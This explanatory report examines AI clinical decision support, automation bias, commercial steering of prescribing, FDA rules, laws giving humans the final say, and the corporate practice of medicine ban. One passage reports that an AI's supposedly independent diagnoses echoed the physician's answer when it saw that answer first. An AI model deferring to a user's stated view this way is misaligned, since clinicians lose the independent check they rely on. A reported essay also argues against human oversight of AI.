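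Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

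The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that a large effect remained after 20 hours of it. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared working with and without AI. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

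Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, an error rate that few hospitals would tolerate in a real product.

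Explanations from the software, a popular remedy for automation bias, don't consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to the same review of medical education. Citations can have the same effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 changed from right to wrong. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions again.

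In 48 of these decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their answer in 8 of 23. The difference is large, though it comes from a small number of cases.

This matters for steering because the vendor's software chooses which papers to show. Trials usually support a sponsor's drug, so a slanted recommendation could come with real and relevant citations. In the earlier example of the arthritis patient, a conscientious physician could open every source, find that the recommended drug works, and still not learn that a cheaper one works as well.

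### When the advice helps

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 70 US physicians of a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with the physician's and point out disagreements. Physicians using ordinary references scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%. In this last group, the AI's input raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

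Specialists using very accurate software may lose even less. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed lung tissue with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists who had been right without the AI agreed with its mistake in only 12 of those.

Automation bias does little damage when software is rarely wrong and its mistakes favour no one in particular. Commercial steering does more harm at the same error rate, because every mistake favours the same company.

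*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of research at the university, says that physicians deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first. It therefore seems sensible to make physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but the AI can be influenced if it sees the physician's answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician went first, against 3% when the AI went first. The AI had read the physician's answer and apparently leaned toward it. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion has to keep the physician's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

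### Should the human have the last word?

Physicians can also make mistakes by overruling software that is right. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA that AI working alone will probably provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, describes keeping a human involved to correct the AI's errors as "likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance.

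Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved results where people alone did better than AI, but made results worse where AI alone did better. One reason for the worse results is that people, especially experts, tend to distrust an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. Another is that physicians may lose skills they no longer practise.

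The randomised trials partly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups of physicians who used it, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both trials used GPT-4 models, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Chanda and colleagues found that their assistant answered 93% of benchmark questions correctly when it ran on GPT-5, compared with 77% for the weakest model without the assistant's search tools.

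Two of the essay's authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the Everett trial, told Narang (2026) that good diagnoses in a study where AI gave second opinions on real emergency cases don't mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Organised medicine rejects the essay's conclusion. "Physicians have to be in the loop," the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

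Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that physicians have professional autonomy because it serves patients, not for its own sake. In their view, if AI support demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients, physicians have no right to ignore it, though they may reject a particular recommendation if they have reasons to think it wrong for that patient.

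On that view, "always defer to the human" is a poor goal, and supporters of the ban should not defend it. But the studies in which AI outperforms humans measure accuracy, which doesn't reveal a bias between equally suitable drugs. As AI improves, human checks on its accuracy become less necessary, but human checks for commercial bias remain as important as before.

### The FDA's independent-review test

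US law on medical software depends heavily on the physician's ability to do this checking. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support for professionals falls outside the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
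3. It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the information it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency gives automation bias as a reason, noting that it can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem the software didn't flag.

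The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. According to Hooper Lundy, exempt software could previously offer only a list of treatments. Now the FDA won't enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms and recent treatment. The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but it still hasn't defined "time-critical". According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the move leaves the agency's overall approach the same.

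The FDA's new leniency toward software that recommends a single drug when only one is appropriate could make it a little easier for vendors to steer physicians toward a sponsor's drug. A single recommendation doesn't remind the physician of the alternatives, as a list of five drugs would. The developer is also the first to judge whether only one drug is appropriate. The leniency wouldn't cover a vendor that recommended its sponsor's drug when others were equally suitable, but someone would have to notice that they were.

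Giving physicians a list of options doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include a program that reads a patient's type of arthritis from the record and ranks the available treatments by priority. The agency wants recommendations to be based on inputs that don't omit "material information", but it doesn't say whether a drug's price is material or ask developers to tell physicians who pays them. It also doesn't address the labelling rules for decision support that drug makers distribute.

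A deeper weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. It doesn't require evidence that physicians review the basis of a recommendation, or that they catch errors when they do. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had the sources in front of them and were told to assess them, yet many abandoned correct answers.

### Pressure to agree

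Physicians in trials have advantages that working physicians lack. In the Everett trial, they spent ten to twelve minutes on each written case, with no patient to examine and no notes to finish. Many entire office visits are not much longer.

Employers can also add pressure. For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026), Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Most didn't expect to lose clinical autonomy, but some thought that savings from AI could turn into pressure to cut costs. One imagined insurers urging doctors to listen to the AI. Another admitted that a contrary opinion from the AI would cause uncertainty. Seven interviews are too few to show how common these worries are.

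Fear of a lawsuit also gives physicians a reason to agree with the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when the AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Following the software does not fully protect a physician, but one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong is harder to defend.

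Suppose a physician thinks two drugs are equally good and the software recommends the more expensive one. If the physician prescribes the cheaper drug and the patient has a bad reaction, the patient's lawyer can ask why the physician ignored the recommendation. The physician would not face that question after prescribing the more expensive drug, and so takes all the legal risk of saving the patient money. The consultation records that Public Citizen wants would help to expose steering by the software, but they would also give future plaintiffs a record of every disagreement. Legislators who require such records could limit their use as evidence against a physician who had a reasonable basis for disagreeing.

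The most serious allegations of pressure to agree with software come from a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The patients' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets for keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the projected days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, individual stays could vary more, but each extra day for one patient would require a shorter stay for another.

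No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The company says it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson called the tool a guide to the care a patient may need and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the patients can argue that using AI instead broke the contract. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) required the company to hand over records on whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. It also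 required documents, going back to November 2017, on pay, performance reviews and discipline for the staff who made care recommendations, but it did not require the source code. In May the court reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

The staff in this case worked for an insurer and were not treating the patients, but the allegations describe a way for a company to turn advice into an order. The software makes a suggestion that staff may reject, and the employer penalizes those who do. An AI vendor on its own can't penalize a hospital's staff, but a hospital chain that owns its vendor could both supply the software and penalize staff for rejecting its suggestions.

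### Laws that give a person the final say

Several legislatures have responded by reserving decisions to licensed people or protecting their power to override AI:

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Health insurers | Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may find that care is not medically necessary |
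| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | Health insurers | A medical director must personally review such denials and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Texas SB 1188, passed in 2025 | Clinicians who use AI in diagnosis | The clinician must review the records AI creates and tell patients about its use |
| Pennsylvania HB 1925, introduced in October 2025 | Insurers, hospitals and clinicians | A person must make the final decision after assessing the individual patient |
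| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Human overseers must be able to override the output and be aware of automation bias |

SB 1120 is the model for much of this. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and from basing its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. The professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history, and state regulators may inspect the software. But federal law governs Medicare's private plans and overrides most state insurance rules for them, so a state law like this would do little for the patients in the nH Predict case.

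It would also do little about vendors that steer treating physicians' decisions. SB 1120 protects patients from insurers that cover too little care, while a drug maker that sponsors an AI assistant usually wants physicians to prescribe more. The Texas law does apply to physicians, but a physician who reads a slanted recommendation and agrees with it has still complied with the law.

Required human review can also become a formality. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If the account is right, a licensed physician still made every decision. Arizona's ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is stricter, but a medical director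 who glances at the patient's file before agreeing could claim to have complied.

How often professionals agree with the software doesn't show whether they are using their own judgment. If a program is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with 950 of 1,000 recommendations, and a reviewer who agreed with 970 might be careless or have missed a few hard cases. A hospital could learn more by adding past cases where the software is known to have been wrong to its staff training and counting how many of the errors its physicians catch.

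Detecting whether software steers physicians toward a sponsor's drug takes a different test, because recommending that drug may not be wrong. The hospital could pick two drugs that suit the same patients equally well and have the software list one first for half its physicians and the other first for the rest. If prescriptions follow the order of the list, the right to override isn't protecting patients from whoever sets that order. The hospital could then have the software list the cheapest of several equally suitable drugs first, which would benefit patients even if no physician overruled it.

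## How exemptions and paper ownership weakened the ban

A hospital that sets the order of a list, or an employer that penalises staff for rejecting the software's advice, can influence physicians without ever dictating a treatment. The corporate practice ban exists to keep companies out of that position, yet by January 2026 hospitals and other corporate entities employed 82% of American physicians, according to the Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions*. Legislators and courts openly exempted many of these employers, usually for reasons that made sense at the time, and investors used contracts to get around the ban. Anyone who wants to apply the ban to AI vendors has to explain why vendors wouldn't also win exemptions or get around it through contracts.

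### From company doctors to opticians

In the late 1800s, companies began hiring physicians and profiting from their services. Some needed care for workers who did dangerous jobs in remote places, and others sold treatment to the public. The AMA responded by condemning any contract that interfered with a physician's practice (Zhu, Rooke-Ley and Fuse Brown, *A Doctrine in Name Only*, 2023). It then lobbied state legislatures to write much of its ethical code into their licensing laws (Fuse Brown and Hall, *Private Equity and the Corporatization of Health Care*, 2024). Many of these laws also banned fee splitting, in which a physician shares professional income with a lay entity.

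Courts supplied much of the reasoning behind the ban. In 1932 the California Supreme Court held in a dental case that a licence holder needs "consciousness, learning, skill and good moral character", none of which a company can have. In 1938 the same court decided *People ex rel State Board of Medical Examiners v Pacific Health Corp*, in which a company that sold medical care to its members argued that its doctors were independent contractors, not employees. The court treated this as a technicality, because the doctors' loyalties were just as divided. One opinion sided with the company, pointing out that it only paid for the care and did not supervise the doctors, although members had to choose from its approved list. An AI vendor accused of corporate practice would probably defend itself in a similar way.

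Several of the early cases involved optometrists. In Oregon, a district attorney accused a company of unlawfully practising optometry and asked the courts to strip it of its corporate privileges. Lawyers trace the state's ban on corporate medicine to the Oregon Supreme Court's decision in that case, *State Ex Rel. Sisemore v. Standard Optical Co* (1947). A concurring judge in the Washington Supreme Court's *State Ex Rel. Standard Optical Co. v. Superior Court* (1943) had already written that a company could not get round the licensing law by employing a licensed optometrist. These are the early cases closest to the worry about a vendor that owns the laboratory whose tests its software recommends, because a company that sells spectacles makes money whenever its optometrist finds that a customer needs them.

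### Who got an exemption, and why

Physicians themselves wanted one of the first exemptions. Until the legislature allowed professional corporations in 1968, California physicians could practise only as individuals or in partnerships, without the legal protections and tax advantages of a company. The legislature also let one physician serve as a corporation's only shareholder, only director, president and treasurer. This helped physicians in solo practice and, later, investors, who needed only one physician's signature.

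The next exemption was for health maintenance organizations, which promised to contain costs by managing care. Medical costs were rising fast in the 1970s, and Congress passed a law in 1973 to encourage these organizations. Courts and officials read most states' licensing laws as barring physicians from working with them, so legislators made exceptions. This went against the ban's basic logic, because supporters of the exemption wanted an organization with money at stake to influence how much care physicians ordered.

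Courts also increasingly accepted that hospitals could employ physicians. The Illinois Supreme Court had warned of "divided loyalty" in 1935, but in *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center* (1997) it exempted licensed hospitals from the ban. It reasoned that the state had licensed them to provide medical care and that they had their own duty to look after patients. The Cicero Institute's bill would apply much the same reasoning to AI companies.

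Other exemptions protect teaching and charitable care. In a court brief, the California Attorney General (2026) lists exemptions for medical schools, nonprofit community clinics and some health maintenance organizations, and attributes them to public policy and conflicts with federal law. A medical school has to employ the physicians who teach its students, and a nonprofit clinic has no shareholders. Some states also exempt nursing homes. According to the American Medical Association's issue brief *Corporate practice of medicine*, almost every state has broad exceptions.

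Refusing an exemption also had drawbacks. California's attorney general concluded in 1971 that even a nonprofit hospital could not employ physicians to provide professional services. Hospitals there and in other strict states turned to staffing companies, which supply physicians under contract. Rooke-Ley and Bowling (2024), in *Controlled But Not Employed*, report that staffing companies backed by private equity now employ about a third of emergency room physicians. Hospitals also use these companies where they are free to hire directly, so the ban only partly explains the companies' role. But in some places it kept nonprofit hospitals from employing emergency physicians and left the business to companies that investors later bought.

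A ban on AI vendors would face similar requests for exemptions. A state that lets hospitals employ physicians would have to decide whether a hospital may also control the clinical content of its own AI system. If so, vendors would have a reason to form joint ventures with hospitals.

### How many physicians work for companies

The Physicians Advocacy Institute found that hospitals employed 59.7% of physicians in January 2026, and other corporate entities, such as insurers and private equity firms, employed 22.3%. The combined share was 52% at the start of 2018, according to Becker's ASC's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent*. Hospitals, which many states allow to employ physicians, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 2026 total. The figures include states that have no ban, so they can't show exactly how much each exemption mattered, but they suggest that open exemptions account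 for more of the change than contracts designed to get around the ban.

Corporate entities own 33.2% of practices and hospitals own 30.6%. Over the eight years, corporate entities acquired 52,300 practices and hospitals acquired 32,800.

These estimates are probably high because, as Becker's ASC notes, the researchers may have counted some physician-owned professional corporations as corporate-owned. The American Medical Association surveys physicians directly and gets lower numbers. Its *More physicians move to practices owned by hospitals & private equity groups* reports that in 2024, 34.5% worked in hospital-owned practices and another 12% worked directly for a hospital. Only 6.5% described their practice as owned by private equity, though that category leaves out insurers and pharmacy chains. A Government Accountability Office report cited in Becker's ASC's *The rapid decline of independent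 physicians in 10 key stats* put 42% of physicians in private practice in 2024, more than double the share of independents that the institute's figures imply. Friendly physician arrangements make counting difficult because an investor can effectively own a practice that belongs to a physician on paper.

Zhu and colleagues found no direct correlation between clear bans and the extent of corporate ownership, and concluded that the bans "have little practical effect". The comparison is rough because states with a ban differ from the others in many ways, and some might have seen even more corporate ownership without one. But if the bans had worked well, there should have been a visible difference between the two groups.

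### How a friendly physician arrangement works

A management company can do no more than a practice's billing and payroll. Rooke-Ley and colleagues describe a range of control that runs from these services, through companies that negotiate with insurers for many practices at once, to investors that use a management company to take over the practice. The friendly physician arrangement is at the far end. It usually works something like this:

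1. The investor sets up a management company and picks a licensed physician to own the practice. This may be the management company's own chief medical officer, who may hold licences in many states and own practices in each.
2. The practice signs a long management contract. The management company takes over premises, staff, billing, scheduling and negotiations with insurers, and the practice has few ways to end the contract.
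3. The practice pays a management fee, which may be a share of revenue, a fixed sum, or costs plus a margin.
4. The management company lends the practice money and takes a claim on its assets as security.
5. The owner signs an agreement not to sell the shares without the management company's consent. The company can also transfer them to another physician of its choice, either after specified events or whenever it likes.

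Not every arrangement includes all five steps. The loan step, for example, comes from the case of Carbon Health, a California clinic company that recently settled with the state. According to DLA Piper, Carbon Health's affiliated practices had to borrow only from the management company, at above-market interest, and the company had first claim on their assets.

Hospitals use the same method. The California Medical Association (2026), the state's main physicians' organization, describes hospitals that make their chief medical officer the owner of a practice. When the hospital replaces the officer, the new officer becomes the owner.

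Rooke-Ley and Bowling describe a physician who was the sole owner of two California professional corporations and also president of the western division of Optum, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth. Unionised physicians at the two practices argued that Optum was part of the same employer. The official who heard the case for the federal labour board found evidence that Optum controlled management, training, marketing and employment policies, but still ruled against the union, apparently because the businesses had no common owner. The record was thin and the ruling doesn't bind other regions, but it shows how much paper ownership can matter.

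### Following the money

Suppose ten physicians work at a practice that collects $10 million a year, and the founders who own it share a profit of $2 million. A management company buys the practice's equipment, lease and name for $12 million, or six years' profit. The company's medical director buys the practice's shares for $100. The practice then borrows $4 million from the company at 12% interest. For simplicity, suppose that revenue and ordinary costs stay the same.

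| Where the $10 million goes each year | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' pay | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Other staff, rent and supplies | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Management fee (15% of revenue) | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Interest to the management company | $0 | $480,000 |
| Payment to the physician who owns the practice on paper | $0 | $20,000 |
| Profit left for the practice's owner | $2,000,000 | $0 |

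The owner still holds every share, but the management company receives $1.98 million of the $2 million that used to be profit. If revenue rises, the company can arrange a higher fee, because the physician who signs for the practice is the company's employee.

Fee-splitting laws may not prevent this. New York forbids management fees that depend on a practice's income, so the company would have trouble charging 15% there. It could try charging a flat $1.5 million, which would bring in the same amount in the first year. In 2006 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a fee of 5% of physicians' revenue but upheld a flat fee, as Fuse Brown and Hall describe. The legislature then changed the law to allow percentage fees for billing and similar services at fair market value. California also allows percentage fees if they match the value of the services.

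Suppose the management company wants each physician to see 26 patients a day instead of 20, and the owner refuses because appointments would be too short. The company can move the shares to a more agreeable physician for another $100. An owner who tried to dismiss the management company would also lose the practice. If a court cancelled the company's right to replace the owner, or a state banned only the replacement clause, the company would still have plenty of leverage because the practice would owe $4 million and have no equipment, lease or name of its own.

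Companies do use these clauses. At a California fertility practice, the management company wanted to dismiss a physician and the owner refused. The company replaced the owner with another physician, and the dismissal went ahead.

Management companies commonly run a practice's information technology, so the one in the example could also choose the physicians' AI assistant, perhaps from a vendor that the same investor owns. California's medical board says a physician must approve the choice of medical equipment, but here that physician would be the medical director who works for the management company.

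### Why it lasted

Courts sometimes looked beyond who owned a practice on paper. In a 1986 Texas case that Fuse Brown and Hall describe, two lay investors took two-thirds of an emergency practice's net profit, could stop the physician from selling it, and decided which of its medical staff worked at the hospital. The court held that the physician was in effect their employee and cancelled the agreement. But other Texas courts upheld contracts that left recruitment, or personnel and billing decisions, with physicians. Because the result depended on each contract's details, investors' lawyers could learn from the losing cases and write terms that courts were more likely to uphold.

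Few cases reached court, partly because the people who knew about an arrangement had little reason to challenge it. Patients seldom know who owns their doctor's practice. The California Attorney General regards a physician who owns a practice only on paper as aiding and abetting the unlicensed practice of medicine, so an owner who reported the investor could lose their medical licence. The founders have already been paid, and the employed physicians may worry about their jobs.

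A rival physician group that had lost a hospital contract sued Envision, a staffing company owned by a private equity firm, accusing the company of controlling its California practice through a friendly physician. The federal court let the case proceed, but Envision pulled out of the state before a final ruling, according to Rooke-Ley and colleagues. The case may have driven Envision out, but it set no final precedent for other companies.

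Medical boards discipline individuals, not companies, so they were badly placed to fill the gap. Regulators also lacked information. Rooke-Ley and colleagues report that federal and state agencies collect little data on who owns or manages physician practices. Many deals are too small to require a report to antitrust authorities, and others are contracts that state reviews of hospital mergers don't cover.

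The contracts discouraged complaints. Physicians often sign noncompete clauses, which stop them from working nearby for a period after they leave, and some promise not to disclose information or criticise the company. Fuse Brown and Hall warn that such promises may keep physicians from raising concerns about billing, staffing or patient safety. In the invented practice, a physician who objected to seeing 26 patients a day might have to move to another city to find work and be barred from explaining why.

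Officials had also lost interest in the ban. Once health maintenance organizations were common, many policymakers saw it as an obstacle to efficient care. Health Justice Monitor's *Reversing the Corporate Practice of Medicine* repeats a campaign group's 2023 claim that 34 states had a ban and none enforced it.

DLA Piper reports that North Carolina's medical board still handles an estimated 30 to 40 cases a year in which corporate practice is the main issue. Its investigators look at who controls the bank accounts and medical records, and compare a practice's total revenue with the profit its owner keeps. An owner who keeps $20,000 from a practice that collects $10 million would have to explain why. This kind of inquiry needs staff who can read accounts and a board that wants to investigate, but it doesn't require a new legal theory.

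### The case for these arrangements

Many physicians enter these arrangements willingly. They get help with billing, technology and insurers, and sometimes a stake in the management company. Founders near retirement can sell for a large sum, as they did in the invented practice, although younger colleagues then lose the chance to become owners. Some practices in financial trouble can choose only between a management company and a hospital. Rooke-Ley and colleagues, who want stricter laws, acknowledge this and add that telehealth companies rely heavily on friendly physicians.

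Outside money can also pay for care that would not otherwise exist. The California Medical Association cites research on a partnership that invested $800 million to create 67 primary care clinics for older patients. But practices also sell to gain bargaining power. Among physicians who sold to a hospital or health system, 79.5% said being able to negotiate higher payment rates was an important reason, according to Becker's ASC's *59% of US physicians are now hospital-employed*. Management companies that combine many practices offer a similar advantage, and insured patients and their employers ultimately pay the higher rates.

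The California Medical Association campaigns for strict enforcement of the ban, and it agreed with the trial court that the fertility company broke the law when it replaced an owner to get a physician dismissed. But it asked the appeal court not to outlaw every contract that lets a lay company remove an owner, because nearly every friendly physician arrangement contains some version of that power. A clause that applies only when the owner retires, becomes disabled or loses a licence keeps the practice running without threatening anyone's judgment.

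The association also argued that even an unlimited power to remove the owner doesn't always give the company control over clinical decisions. A practice might have other directors, or a chief medical officer whose authority survives a change of owner. The association conceded that a new owner could remove these protections, which is a serious weakness because the company chooses the new owner. The state's attorney general would prohibit an unlimited power, while the association would have courts examine who set up the practice, who manages it and what the managers have done before.

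The association's test would be fairer to honest companies, but it requires detailed investigations that most states have seldom carried out. The attorney general's rule is much easier to enforce, since an official can find an unlimited removal clause by reading the contract.

The association's best examples are nonprofits that receive federal money to care for frail older people at home and to treat people with HIV. In California, these nonprofits aren't exempt from the ban, so they have to provide medical care through friendly physicians. A court that outlawed the whole arrangement could disrupt that care, but the attorney general's narrower rule would let the nonprofits keep the arrangement without an unlimited right to replace the owner. The legislature could also add an exemption for these nonprofits, as it has done for community clinics.

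## What enforcement has achieved since 2025

Friendly physician arrangements lasted mainly because hardly anyone challenged them. Since 2025, three states have passed laws aimed at the contracts behind them, and California's attorney general has made two large companies agree to rewrite theirs. The first major lawsuit over Oregon's law, the strictest, came in April 2026, and the hospital system involved dropped its plan within a month. A rewritten ban can therefore work, at least against a new and careless arrangement. It is harder to tell how well it would work against a careful one, because the main cases have settled before any court ruled.

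### Oregon's rewritten ban

Oregon passed Senate Bill 951 in 2025 and amended it the same year with House Bill 3410. According to *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), the restrictions took effect on 1 January 2026 for arrangements formed since 9 June 2025. Older arrangements have until 1 January 2029 to comply.

Neither a management company nor its officers, employees or contractors may own most of the shares in a practice that it manages, so the company cannot use its own medical director as the owner on paper. The company may not vote the shares or finance the purchase of a majority of them. It may restrict or force a transfer of the shares only for listed reasons, such as the owner's death, disability or loss of a licence, or a breach of the management contract. It also may not exercise de facto control in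 a way that affects care, and the statute lists the decisions this covers, from hiring clinicians to setting billing policy.

The amendment added an exception that allows a physician to be a director or officer of both the management company and the practice if the physician owns less than 25% of the practice and takes no pay from the company for the role. Both businesses must also date from before 2024.

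The legislature also barred management companies and hospitals from enforcing agreements that stop their physicians from disclosing information or criticising the company or hospital. Such an agreement can still bind physicians who have left or who accepted it in a negotiated settlement, but former employees can always report in good faith what they believe is a breach of the law. Most noncompete clauses are also void, even those signed before the law passed. The main exceptions are for physicians with a stake of at least 1.5% and for recruits in whom the practice has invested heavily.

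Violations count as unlawful trade practices. The attorney general can seek civil penalties and court orders, and private parties can sue for their losses, punitive damages and legal fees. A medical board usually can't act against a management company, so these remedies matter at least as much as the prohibitions.

In the invented practice of ten physicians described earlier, the company's medical director bought all the shares for $100, and the company could transfer them to someone else at will. Oregon's law would forbid both arrangements, and it would also forbid the company to require 26 patients a day. But Elliott and colleagues mention no cap on management fees or on ordinary loans to a practice, so the company might still collect its 15% of revenue and the interest on its loans. The practice's owner could at least bargain over the fee without the company taking the shares away in response.

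The clause on breach of contract could weaken this protection. The management company usually drafts the contract, so it could set targets that the practice is bound to miss and then replace the owner for missing them. A judge might treat that as de facto control, but the owner would have to go to court for a ruling.

The largest gap is the exemption of hospitals and their clinics from the rules on ownership and control, since hospitals employ more American physicians than any other kind of company. Telehealth companies with no clinic in Oregon are exempt only from the rules on owning and voting shares. The law also leaves out dentists and optometrists, even though the state's ban began with an optometry case in 1947.

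### Narrower laws in California and Vermont

California and Vermont aimed their new laws at particular investors. California's governor signed Senate Bill 351 on 6 October 2025. According to the state's Attorney General, it extends the medical board's existing limits on lay companies to private equity groups and hedge funds. DLA Piper gives a similar account of Vermont's Act 133.

| | Oregon | California | Vermont |
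|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 951 and HB 3410 | SB 351 | Act 133 |
| Date | 2026 for new arrangements, 2029 for old ones | Signed October 2025 | In force since July 2026 |
| Whose control it limits | Management companies and the people who run them | Private equity groups and hedge funds | Private equity groups and hedge funds |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general and private parties | Attorney general | Providers who have suffered from a breach can sue |
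| Remedies | Penalties, damages, punitive damages, court orders, legal fees | Court orders and the state's legal costs; offending contract terms are void | Damages, court orders, legal fees |

SB 351 covers only private equity groups and hedge funds, so it would not apply if an insurer or software company without such backing took control of a California practice. The state would have to rely on its older, general ban, which is still quite strong, as the settlements below show. Vermont partly makes up for its narrower prohibition by requiring all health facilities and management companies to report who owns them, whatever the type of investor. Regulators elsewhere have lacked this information.

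### The emergency rooms in Eugene

Eugene Emergency Physicians, a group of about 41 clinicians, had staffed emergency rooms in and around Eugene, Oregon, for 35 years. Late in 2025 the nonprofit hospital system PeaceHealth invited other companies to bid for the work. On 3 February 2026 it announced that it had chosen ApolloMD, a staffing company based in Atlanta.

A few days later, according to Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), ApolloMD registered a company called Lane Emergency Physicians, after the county around Eugene. Its only owner, Johne Chapman, was a physician working near Chicago whom ApolloMD had named its medical director of the year. Chapman obtained an Oregon licence only after ApolloMD had won the contract. Apart from its name, the company had no connection with the county, and it shared ApolloMD's address in Atlanta.

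ApolloMD and PeaceHealth told state officials that Chapman was independent. They said Chapman took no pay from ApolloMD or its affiliates and that nobody else could transfer the shares or appoint officers. The arrangement they described fits Oregon's rules fairly well. But PeaceHealth wrote in its own fact sheet that it was moving to ApolloMD, and ApolloMD was advertising the physician jobs under its own name.

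The local group, one of its physicians and a former patient sued in April. One of the group's lawyers was Hayden Rooke-Ley, whose research on friendly physician arrangements appears earlier. The group asked a federal court to keep it in place until the case ended, and hearings began on 27 April. Testimony revealed that ApolloMD and the new company had no written contracts with each other.

*Federal judge in Eugene says ApolloMD officials were dishonest under oath* (Eckert, 2026) reports that on the fourth day of hearings, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai called two witnesses, ApolloMD's chief executive and Chapman, dishonest with the court. A PeaceHealth executive had testified that ApolloMD's bid was attractive because the company had a "playbook". The judge reasoned that if the playbook was ApolloMD's, ApolloMD was the coach. He called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink" and said the lack of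 written contracts had allowed ApolloMD to conceal its control.

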